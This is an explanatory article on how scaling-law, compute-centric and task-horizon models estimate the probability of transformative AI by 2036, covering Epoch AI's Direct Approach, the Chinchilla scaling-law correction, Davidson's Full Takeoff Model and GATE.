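# The probability of transformative AI by 2036 in scaling-law, compute-centric and task-horizon models

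## What these models forecast and how a probability for 2036 is read from them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that, if widely deployed, would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), attempts to predict its arrival from measurable quantities go back to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who compared how many operations per second computers and the human brain perform. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra asked instead how much computation it would take to train a system like the brain. Since 2023 several groups have built more detailed models. Some start from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how an AI system's prediction error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. Others simulate the growth of computing power together with the automation of AI research, or extrapolate the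 length of the tasks that AI agents can complete.

Each of these models produces a probability distribution over the dates when its milestone could arrive. The 2036 probability is the probability that the milestone arrives by the end of 2036. Two models can give different figures because they use different inputs or forecast different milestones, or because only one forecaster assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

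### Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Our World in Data's *Notable AI models by training computation, parameters, and training data* uses a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI that counts initial training and later fine-tuning. When a developer publishes no figure, Epoch AI estimates one, for instance from the hardware and training time. For its least certain estimates, the 90% confidence range extends a factor of 31 in either direction. The overall trend is clearer than the individual figures. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026.

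Better methods also let developers reach the same result with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures this as a factor per year. If a given capability takes a third of the compute it took a year ago, efficiency has grown 3x. Despite the name, the measure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates efficiency gains with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the whole curve to the left, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain.

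Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some base year. Suppose training compute grows 4x in a year and efficiency grows 3x. Effective compute then grows 12x, which means last year's methods would have needed 12 times last year's compute to do as well. After a second such year, it has grown 144x. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives similar estimates of about 4.5x a year for compute and 3x for efficiency, or more than 10x together.

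*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) contains an early calculation of this kind. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold, and efficiency on one image-recognition task grew 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. This figure estimates how much more compute a developer would have needed to match the systems of 2018 by enlarging those of 2012, with more parameters, more data and some tuning.

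The base year matters when comparing models. If efficiency grows 3x a year, the same task requires 27 times as much compute with 2020 methods as with 2023 methods.

Effective compute also simplifies progress in algorithms by treating it as a single dimension, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its paper on *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the economy. If a new method helps large training runs more than small ones, the curve of performance against compute becomes steeper as well as moving left, and no single efficiency factor describes the gain. The calculation also needs a measure of when two systems are equally capable, and the result may depend on the measure. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project called the idea that one number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught", though its model still uses effective compute.

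### A requirement, a path and the date at which they meet

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* shows most plainly the skeleton that nearly all of these forecasts share. The modeller sets a training requirement, T, which is the effective compute that the milestone would take. The modeller also projects how much effective compute the largest training run could use in each future year. In Epoch AI's version this is the product of three quantities:

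effective compute = A × I × F

A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year, I is the dollars a developer could invest in one training run, and F is the number of operations per dollar. The milestone arrives in the first year that A × I × F exceeds T.

Suppose, for illustration, that T is a million times the effective compute of the largest training run at the end of 2026. If effective compute grows 12x a year, it reaches T after about five and a half years, in mid-2032. At 3.5x a year, it reaches T after about eleven years, around the start of 2038, which is too late for the 2036 deadline. Over the ten years to the end of 2036, growth of 12x a year multiplies effective compute by about 60 billion, and growth of 3.5x a year by about 280,000. A low probability for 2036 therefore requires a very large T, slow growth, or some of both.

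Nobody knows T or the growth rates precisely, so modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. They draw each uncertain input from a probability distribution, run the model, record the crossing date, and repeat many times. The 2036 probability is the share of runs in which the crossing comes by the end of 2036. It depends on the judgement used to choose the input distributions, and more runs add no evidence about the inputs.

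The families of models differ mainly in how they set the requirement and the path. Epoch AI's Direct Approach calculates the requirement from a scaling law and projects the path by extending past trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. In compute-centric simulations, such as Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, the requirement is an input that relies on comparisons with the human brain, and most of the modelling concerns the path. In these simulations, research spending improves hardware and algorithms, and AI takes over a growing share of tasks, which speeds up further progress.

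Task-horizon models rest on measurements by the evaluation organisation METR. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert would take to complete it. An AI agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. The simplest task-horizon forecasts leave out compute and extend the trend in time horizons over calendar time until it reaches a chosen length. The AI Futures Project combines time horizons with compute. It uses the trend to work out how much effective compute a milestone requires, then simulates the path towards it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers.

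### The milestones, in order

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that forecasters define advanced AI in different ways. A probability therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses. Four milestones matter most for 2036.

The nearest milestone is the Automated Coder, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines roughly as an AI capable enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Because a simulation requires a more exact definition, the group's model counts an AI as an Automated Coder if, running on 5% of a present-day company's compute, it could keep coding work moving as fast as human coders would without any AI.

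The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that can do all AI research well enough to make human researchers unnecessary. Besides coding skill, it must match the best human researcher in what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

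AI able to do all cognitive work is a broader target, because it includes fields such as law, management and medicine. The AI Futures Project's version is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months of preparation and the resources of a large technology company. The group describes its translation from research skill to general ability as very rough. Other modellers refer to automating 100% of tasks. These differences in wording can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every human occupation.

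Transformative AI comes last in the order because it is defined by its effect on the whole world, but the models don't require that effect to have happened. In Epoch AI's interactive model, transformative AI is achieved once effective compute passes the requirement, even if nobody has put the system to work yet. Transformative AI also might not come last, because Epoch AI treats scientific research as a task whose cheap automation would probably be transformative, and AI could master research before it could do every other kind of cognitive work.

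Reaching an earlier milestone does not guarantee reaching the next one by 2036. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI goes from a Superhuman AI Researcher to far beyond the best humans within months. In others the acceleration fades, and further progress has to wait for more computing power. Phil Trammell gives another reason for delay in a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* page. Automated research could supply millions of virtual researchers, he argues, but the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining their work may limit what they achieve. The 2036 probability for the Automated Coder is therefore an upper limit on the probability of any milestone that has to follow it. If 80% of runs reach the Automated Coder by 2036, and 70% of those also reach a later milestone by then, the later milestone has a probability of 56%.

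### Reading the distribution

A cumulative distribution shows, for each year, the share of runs in which the milestone has arrived by then. The year this share passes 10% is the 10th-percentile date, and the year it passes 50% is the median. If the probability for 2036 is below 10%, the 10th-percentile date is after 2036.

The probability for 2036 depends on a forecast's spread as well as its median. Two invented forecasts, both made at the end of 2026, have the same median at the end of 2045, nineteen years later. The middle two-thirds of the probability covers waits of 7 to 52 years in the first and 13 to 28 years in the second. If the waiting times follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the first forecast gives a probability of about 26% by the end of 2036 and the second about 5%. To get below 10% with that median, a forecaster must be rather confident that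 the milestone is not close.

Real forecasts tend to be skewed toward late dates as well as wide. In the August 2026 forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, the gap between the median and the 90th percentile is about three to sixteen times as long as the gap between the 10th percentile and the median, depending on the forecaster. A long tail of late dates makes the average date later but doesn't rule out early ones.

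A 2036 probability also depends on how runs in which the milestone never arrives are counted. Until January 2024, Epoch AI rescaled its distribution so that the probabilities up to 2100 added up to one, which made every figure conditional on arrival this century. If 9% of runs reach the milestone by 2036 and 80% by 2100, rescaling raises the 2036 probability from 9% to just over 11%.

### What the modellers believe, and what they assume about a slowdown

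Modellers do not necessarily believe the distribution their simulation produces. Epoch AI describes its interactive model's output as an illustration of what well-informed extrapolation would predict, and warns readers not to take it as the authors' overall view. The AI Futures Project publishes its model's output under each author's settings alongside that author's "all-things-considered" forecast. The same code produces a different distribution for each author because only some of the settings are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

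The adjustments go in both directions. Eli Lifland expects the Automated Coder later than his model does, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and partly because a shortage of training data could slow progress. He then shortens the time from that milestone to the later ones, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production. These corrections are reasonable, but they are judgements that a reader cannot reproduce by running the model. A forecaster's overall probability can therefore be above ten percent when the model's is below it, or the reverse.

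Many of the forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Since August 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The group's earlier position was unclear, because its supplementary material implied an allowance for slowdowns while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed none. The November update from Lifland and colleagues again assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but in the same post they call for a pause in frontier development, so they are not predicting that nobody will slow down. Shortages of chips, electricity or money can hold development back without anyone choosing to, and they belong in the projected path of effective compute rather than in this condition.

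Converting a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown into an unconditional one requires the probability of a slowdown and the probability of reaching the milestone by 2036 despite it. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance without a slowdown, a slowdown is 25% likely, and the chance of reaching the milestone would then be 20%. The unconditional probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. Even if a slowdown were certain to delay the milestone past 2036, it would have to be more than 83% likely to bring the unconditional probability below 10%.

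## Scaling-law theory: Epoch's Direct Approach

The training requirement is the hardest of these inputs to estimate. Cotra's 2020 report derived it from six comparisons with biology, which together spanned more than twenty orders of magnitude. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposes calculating it from a scaling law instead. This method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, estimates the compute needed to train a language model that writes scientific papers an expert could not distinguish from a human scientist's.

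### The gap between a model and human text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to their losses:

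L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of the text. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after a 70-billion-parameter model that the team then trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

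With the original fitted values, the floor is 1.69 nats, and the two penalties add 0.23 for a model of Chinchilla's size. This means Chinchilla typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 15%, compared with 18% for an ideal predictor.

Barnett and Besiroglu start from the standard result in information theory that loss equals the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If E is the entropy of human text, then any loss above E is divergence, and Chinchilla's 0.23 nats per token measure how much its text differs from human text.

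### How much text a judge needs

Suppose an ideal judge reads a text that is equally likely to come from a human or a model. The judge knows the probability each source would give to every token and updates the odds after each one. On average, each token moves the log odds towards the truth by the divergence, so the smaller the divergence, the more the judge must read to identify the source.

A judge who stops at 90% confidence needs odds of 9 to 1, and ln(9) is 2.20 nats. One in ten of these verdicts will be wrong, so the average net evidence for the truth is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76 nats. Writing h for this evidence threshold and ΔL for the gap L − E, the expected number of tokens is

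K = h / ΔL

For Chinchilla, K is 1.76 / 0.23, or about 8 tokens. An ideal judge would recognise it within a sentence.

People are much worse at this than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the result by a slowdown factor, S:

K = S × h / ΔL

The slowdown factor can represent a judge who updates too little on each token, or one who notices only part of the evidence. Noticing one-fiftieth of the evidence is equivalent to a slowdown of 50. The interactive model's default slowdown has a median of 53, a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. At the median slowdown, Chinchilla could pass as human for about 400 tokens.

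These values come from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the slowdown factor by showing volunteers a text one word at a time, paying them for quick and well-calibrated verdicts, and comparing their speed with the ideal. Epoch AI describes the factor as perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model because reliable data is lacking.

The tokens in a text depend on one another, so the derivation also assumes that language is a stationary ergodic process, meaning that its statistics don't drift and can all be learned from a long enough sample. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language is not like this, since a word may depend on text arbitrarily far back.

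### From a scientific paper to a training requirement

The remaining choice is how long the model's text must stay indistinguishable from human writing. Epoch AI takes scientific research as its transformative task and an average paper, about 5,600 tokens, as its reference point. It uses an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers.

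With a slowdown of 53 and a length of 21,000 tokens, rearranging the formula gives the gap ΔL that the model has to reach as 53 × 1.76 / 21,000, or about 0.0044 nats per token. That is roughly one-fiftieth of Chinchilla's gap.

The Chinchilla law converts this into compute. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and for any budget some split between parameters and data gives the lowest loss. With the best split, the gap shrinks in proportion to

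C^(−αβ/(α+β))

where C is training compute. The original exponents, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, make the combined exponent 0.155. Halving the gap therefore takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 88 times as much compute. (The rounded exponents printed in the paper, 0.34 and 0.28, give 91 times.) Shrinking the gap fiftyfold takes between five and six halvings, which puts the requirement at about 6 × 10^34 FLOP, a hundred billion times the compute used for Chinchilla.

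Each halving takes so much compute that modest changes in the guessed inputs have enormous effects. If the text only has to hold up for the length of one average paper, the requirement falls by a factor of about 5,000, to about 10^31 FLOP, even though the length falls by a factor of less than four.

### The 2024 correction

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the published values did not fit the data. They recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of the original figures, then fitted the same formula again. The published formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, in line with their two other estimation methods. The new formula fits the data much better and also gives about 20.

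One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting software had stopped before reaching the best values because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. This also explained why the published confidence intervals were so narrow. The replicators calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the original team had probably done fewer than 500.

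The table applies both fits to the example above.

| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E (nats per token) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponents α and β | 0.339 and 0.285 | 0.348 and 0.366 |
| Gap at Chinchilla's size (nats per token) | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Compute needed to halve the gap | 88x | 49x |
| Requirement in the example | 6 × 10^34 FLOP | 3 × 10^32 FLOP |

The correction lowers the requirement because the floor is higher, which puts existing models closer to it, and because each further halving of the gap takes less compute. In the example, the requirement falls about 200-fold.

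A fit to a different dataset gives some support to the lower estimate of the compute needed to halve the reducible loss. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports exponents of 0.353 for models trained on the web-text collection C4, which imply that each halving takes about 51 times as much compute. This is only a partial check, because the fit set α and β equal in advance and used C4 results from Hoffmann and colleagues. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the Chinchilla advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data. But that advice depends on the ratio of the exponents, while the Direct Approach also depends on their absolute size and on the irreducible loss.

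Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* ran Epoch AI's original Python notebook in May 2024 with both the original and corrected values to see how much the correction would move the forecast. The median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, and the median arrival date moved from 2054 to 2044. The probability of transformative AI rose from 10% to 19% by 2030 and from 43% to 62% by 2050. The notebook's assumptions differ from those of the interactive model, so the size of the shift is more informative than the dates. The notebook's 2030 figures imply a probability by 2036 of at least 10% with the original values and at least 19% with the corrected ones.

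### From a requirement to a date

The interactive model, released in May 2023, compares the requirement with a projection of effective compute, the product of investment, hardware and algorithms described earlier. The largest training run initially costs about $60 million. Spending then grows quickly until it approaches a ceiling of 0.014% to 1.5% of gross world product (80% range), or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the 2023 level. Hardware starts at 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar and follows the past trend in the speed of graphics processors, plus a gain from specialised chips. The projection of algorithmic efficiency is based on the trend in computer vision, adjusted for other kinds of AI, with a limit on the total gain.

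Epoch AI also adjusts the compute requirement in two ways. It lowers the probability of requirements near or below 10^25 FLOP, because developers had already trained models on that scale without producing transformative AI. Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI also shrinks each requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP to five-sevenths on a logarithmic scale, which lowers requirements above that level.

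In the example with the original exponents, the five-sevenths rule lowers 6 × 10^34 FLOP to about 10^32. The model's largest run in 2023 used about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so effective compute has to grow about four-million-fold. At 12x a year, the illustrative pace from the previous section, that growth takes about six years, until 2029.

Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, recorded the model's output with Epoch AI's default inputs in 2023: a median of 2036, with a 70% probability of transformative AI by 2050 and 80% by 2100. That median implies a probability of about 50% by 2036. However, Epoch AI's graphs at that time were conditional on transformative AI arriving by 2100, and if the median was too, the unconditional probability by 2036 was closer to 40%. Epoch AI did not present these figures as its staff's overall view. Superforecasters' inputs, which assume slower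 growth in spending and efficiency, moved the median to 2065.

The model's default forecast has since moved earlier. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its range for growth in spending from 34–91% a year to 146–246% a year, after switching from the trend for the very largest training runs in its dataset to the trend for all significant ones. Convergence Analysis obtained a median of 2033 in May 2024. Epoch AI's page now gives a median of 2029, with a probability of 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050, so the current probability for 2036 must lie between 57% and 85%.

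More than half of the probability falls before 2031 because spending grows fastest in those years. If spending triples every year, the cost of a training run rises from $60 million to $165 billion, near the middle of the range for the spending ceiling, in a little over seven years. In simulations that haven't reached the compute requirement by then, further progress must come mainly from hardware and algorithms. The model also gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2025. Since it didn't, those simulations can be removed, which lowers the probability of arrival by 2030 from 57% to about 52%.

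These results still use the uncorrected scaling law. The page also lists A as 306 instead of the original paper's 406, which lowers the requirement by only a factor of two to three. Switching to the corrected law would lower the requirement by far more and raise the 2036 probability.

### Does indistinguishable text imply ability?

The method depends on the premise that if nobody can distinguish a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert. Barnett and Besiroglu trace the idea to Alan Turing's imitation game and illustrate it with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to recognise a program's play, and nearly all games are shorter than that, the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster, because any weakness large enough to lose games would also reveal that it was a program.

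Science is a harder case because researchers run experiments before writing a paper, and a model could learn to write a convincing account of an experiment that never took place. A defender of the method can reply that a model would have to be able to do the research to reliably produce papers reporting true and new results, but this assumes a judge who can tell whether the results are true.

Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge special tools and unlimited time, which makes passing the test good evidence of competence. But such a judge should also have a small slowdown factor, which pushes the estimated date later. Reducing the factor from 53 to 3 multiplies the requirement in the corrected example by about ten million. When Convergence Analysis set the range to 2–5 in the interactive model, the median moved from 2033 to 2076. A high slowdown factor gives an early date but assumes a judge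 who misses most of the evidence, so fooling that judge is weaker evidence of the model's ability.

Averages cause a further problem. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) points out that a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make a glaring mistake, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures. The derivation assumes that the judge's confidence builds up in small steps, so that the judge stops just past the threshold. A single glaring mistake would break that assumption.

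The formula is particularly vulnerable to such mistakes because developers measure loss on human text, while the judge in the test reads the model's text, including whatever follows from the model's earlier errors. Divergence measured on human text nearly equals divergence measured on the model's text when the model and human writers give similar probabilities to everything. The two can differ greatly if the model sometimes writes things that no human would, and the true requirement is then higher than the formula gives.

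### Extending the law by eleven orders of magnitude

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. Their experiments with fixed compute budgets went up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The requirement in the example exceeds that largest budget by about eleven orders of magnitude under the corrected fit and thirteen under the original.

Barnett and Besiroglu defend the extrapolation by noting that similar power laws have held over many orders of magnitude for text, images and other kinds of data, and in reinforcement learning. They accept that the formula may have the wrong shape, and that its parameter values apply only to the models and data used to fit it. That data was internet text, and scientific writing may scale differently.

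Newer tests give reasons for caution about extrapolating the Chinchilla law. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the law fits its original data well but predicts less accurately as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted models grows. *Skaling* (2026) tests the law on the Farseer collection of training runs and finds errors three to four times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. Both tests extrapolate over a tiny fraction of the distance that the Direct Approach has to cover.

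Such errors would cause long delays only if they were large or if growth in effective compute had already slowed. If, from Chinchilla's scale onwards, the combined exponent were 10% smaller than in the corrected fit, the requirement in the example would rise about ninefold. At growth of 12x a year, that would delay the date by less than a year.

An error in the floor, E, is more serious. The corrected estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03 nats, about seven times the gap that the model in the example must reach. Including five outlying training runs, which Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their main fit, raises the estimate from 1.82 to 1.89. The fitted floor may also differ from the true entropy of text, because a model that can read only a limited stretch of text will miss some patterns however large it is. If the true entropy were 0.03 nats below the fitted floor, a model following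 the law would always stay at least 0.03 nats per token away from human text. With a slowdown of 53, a judge could then tell the model's text from a human's after about 3,000 tokens, roughly half a paper, however much compute was used to train the model.

The amount of data needed is also a practical obstacle. Even under the corrected law, the best split of compute in the example uses about 2 × 10^16 training tokens, some 16,000 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. A real training run would not need that many, because much of the projected growth in effective compute comes from better methods. But those methods would have to make up for the missing text, and a law fitted to larger models and datasets cannot show whether they will.

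### An upper bound, and models that do more than predict text

Imitating human work is harder than matching its quality. As Barnett and Besiroglu point out, a program can be excellent at Go and play nothing like a human. The compute needed to produce work indistinguishable from a human's is therefore a "soft" upper bound on the compute needed to produce equally good work. It is soft because it depends on the scaling law and the other inputs being right. The bound does not hold if the fitted floor is too high, as in the case above.

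Using an upper bound as a central estimate makes the forecast too late. Epoch AI's five-sevenths rule is meant to correct for this. It assumes the bound is unlikely to exceed the true requirement by more than a few orders of magnitude if models like today's remain the dominant approach. In the example with the original exponents, the rule divides the requirement by about 600. No measurement supports the fraction, and a different one would be just as easy to defend. The direction of the bias still helps in judging whether the 2036 probability is below ten percent, because leaving the upper bound uncorrected makes that probability too low.

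Developments since 2023 have strengthened the case for treating the figure as an upper bound. After the initial training on text, developers now train models further by rewarding correct or useful answers, and they run them as agents that use tools and test their own work. Neither step has to make a model's text more like human text. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated that by March 2026 well-configured agents could complete half of a class of software tasks that would take a human between a month and several years. The resulting code works, even though a judge might easily recognise it as machine-written.

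The estimate applies to tasks whose results are easy to check, and the author thinks that the task length at 90% reliability is much shorter. Results in scientific research are often hard to check, so success in software doesn't show that post-training can automate science. It does show that AI can become competent at long tasks by a route that the Chinchilla law doesn't describe and the Direct Approach has no term for. A modeller can allow for this route by lowering the requirement or counting it as algorithmic progress, but must then make another judgement about how much to allow.

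Commercial training runs also depart from the scaling law's optimal split between parameters and data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes developers training smaller models on far more data than the 20 tokens per parameter that minimise loss, because smaller models are cheaper to run. This hardly affects the forecast. Under the corrected fit, a model trained with Chinchilla's compute but ten times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters has the same loss as an optimal model trained with about 40% less compute.

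### Epoch AI's later work

The last entry in the interactive model's change log is from March 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter *What AI can currently do is not the story* addresses the problem that the Direct Approach was built to solve. It argues that extending past trends often works well for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but is a poor guide to tasks that AI cannot yet do. Epoch AI expects the latter to provide most of the future economic gains.

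Epoch AI's more elaborate 2025 model, *GATE*, sets its compute requirement in a way that the paper describes as inspired by Moravec and Cotra, rather than with the Direct Approach. It relates the compute used for training and running AI to the share of economic tasks that AI can automate. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) likewise groups GATE's requirement with Cotra's and with that of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which predates the Direct Approach.

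## Compute-centric simulations: the Full Takeoff Model and GATE

Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He built it to study takeoff speed, which he defines as the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The simulation also gives a date for each milestone.

### The requirement and the gap

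Davidson's final milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can readily perform essentially every cognitive task as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that a firm could profitably make the necessary engineering and workflow changes within a year if it prioritized them. Cognitive tasks include any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, and Davidson weights them by their economic value in 2020. AGI in this sense can arrive years before employers automate these tasks.

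Davidson took his probability distribution for the training requirement from Cotra's 2020 report, so it depends on her comparisons with biology. The median is about 10^36 FLOP. This figure is for 2022 algorithms in the published results and for 2020 algorithms in the report. The difference matters little because Davidson assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, so two years of progress would less than double it.

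The second input is the gap between the compute needed for 20% of tasks and the compute needed for all of them. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), and he considers one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. With his best guess and the median requirement for all tasks, AI could do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP.

The evidence for this number is loose. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Brain sizes suggest a smaller gap. In the data he uses, a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points if the relationship held that far. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, which implies a gap of two orders of magnitude. Davidson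 calls this extrapolation heroic. It also treats intelligence as a single scale, but AI can be far better at some tasks than at others, which would widen the gap.

### One simulated year

At each step, the simulation calculates the share of tasks AI can do with the effective compute of the largest training run, then updates algorithmic efficiency, operations per dollar and spending for the next step. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the simulation's three core production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines human labour, capital and effective compute.

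Spending changes at a point Davidson calls "wake-up", when AI can automate about 6% of tasks and investors recognise its potential. From then on, the share of the world's AI computing power used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. World spending on computing power doubles about every three years. Human input to hardware research grows 17% a year instead of about 4%, and human input to software research grows 25% instead of about 20%.

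Without help from AI, effective compute grows about 5x a year at first, then about 2.5x a year once the largest training run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips. Partial automation of research and the wider economy speeds up this growth and shortens the time AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of tasks by a factor of about 2.5.

### How research becomes software progress

Both the Full Takeoff Model and GATE use an equation from the economics of growth to relate research to progress. For software it is

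rate of improvement = research input × S^(1−β)

S is the level of algorithmic efficiency, and the rate of improvement is how much S rises per year. Research input is the effort put into improving algorithms. The diminishing-returns exponent, β, determines how much harder further improvements become as software gets better.

Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of S = research input × S^(−β)

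If β is zero, a constant research effort produces steady exponential growth. If β is positive, the growth rate falls as S rises, so research input has to keep growing to keep the growth rate steady. At β = 1, a constant effort adds the same absolute amount to S every year. A negative β would mean each discovery makes the next one easier.

Estimates of β come from comparing past research effort with past progress. Under the equation, S grows in proportion to cumulative research input raised to the power 1/β. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative software research has produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, which corresponds to a β of 0.8. For hardware, he estimates about five doublings, or a β of 0.2. If cumulative software research grows 25% a year, efficiency grows 1.25 × 25%, or about 31% a year, and doubles every 2.2 years.

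*GATE* writes the research input as θ × I^λ, where I is annual research spending and θ is a constant that matches the equation to current growth. λ is below one because doubling the budget doesn't double the useful work. Some of the money raises salaries, and some researchers duplicate one another's efforts. *GATE* sets λ at 0.14 and its version of β at 0.32. For software research by humans, *GATE* and Davidson's model both assume 1.25 doublings. *GATE* uses a lower β because λ already discounts the effort.

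Under GATE's default values, efficiency gains depend heavily on growing research budgets. Efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year, which doubles it annually. At that rate it would rise about 1,100-fold in ten years, but the equation gives a rise of only about 40-fold if research spending stays constant.

### The Monte Carlo results and the probability for 2036

The table gives the date by which each share of runs in Davidson's Monte Carlo simulation had reached a milestone. Dates are in decimal years, so 2029.1 is early February 2029.

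| Share of runs | Wake-up | AI could automate 20% of tasks | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2024.0 | 2024.8 | 2025.2 |
| 10% | 2026.6 | 2027.7 | 2029.1 |
| 20% | 2028.7 | 2030.0 | 2032.2 |
| 50% | 2036.6 | 2038.3 | 2043.2 |
| 80% | 2055.3 | 2058.8 | 2070.6 |
| 90% | 2083.1 | 2088.2 | 2100 or later |

These figures count the runs in which AGI never arrives, so they need no correction for that. The end of 2036 is 2037.0 on this scale, which falls between the 20% and 50% rows. Assuming that probability accumulates evenly between them,

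20% + 30% × (2037.0 − 2032.2) / (2043.2 − 2032.2) = 33%

The model ran from 2022, and some of its runs reached AGI before now. Early December 2026 is about 2026.9, and the same method gives the share of runs that had reached AGI by then:

1% + 9% × (2026.9 − 2025.2) / (2029.1 − 2025.2) = 5%

Since AGI has not arrived, we can drop those runs. The probability that it arrives by the end of 2036 is then (33 − 5) / (100 − 5), or about 30%. Using a lognormal curve instead of a straight line between the published dates gives 32%.

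*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045 instead of 2043.2. If only the median moved, the 33% probability would fall to 31%. Davidson's own opinion was similar to his model's output. He wrote in 2023 that AGI probably could not be trained by about 2035. The model would give a probability below 10% for 2036 only if its 10th-percentile date were nearly eight years later.

The 30% estimate is adjusted for AGI not having arrived since 2023, but not for how fast the inputs have grown. Davidson chose a deliberately conservative 2.5-year doubling time for algorithmic efficiency, since most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one to two years. He estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI two to five years earlier. Shifting the whole distribution earlier by that much would raise the original 33% to between 39% and 47%.

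### The "crunch time" update

An early 2025 update to the Full Takeoff Model concluded that "crunch time", its name for the years between wake-up and full automation, might be about to begin.

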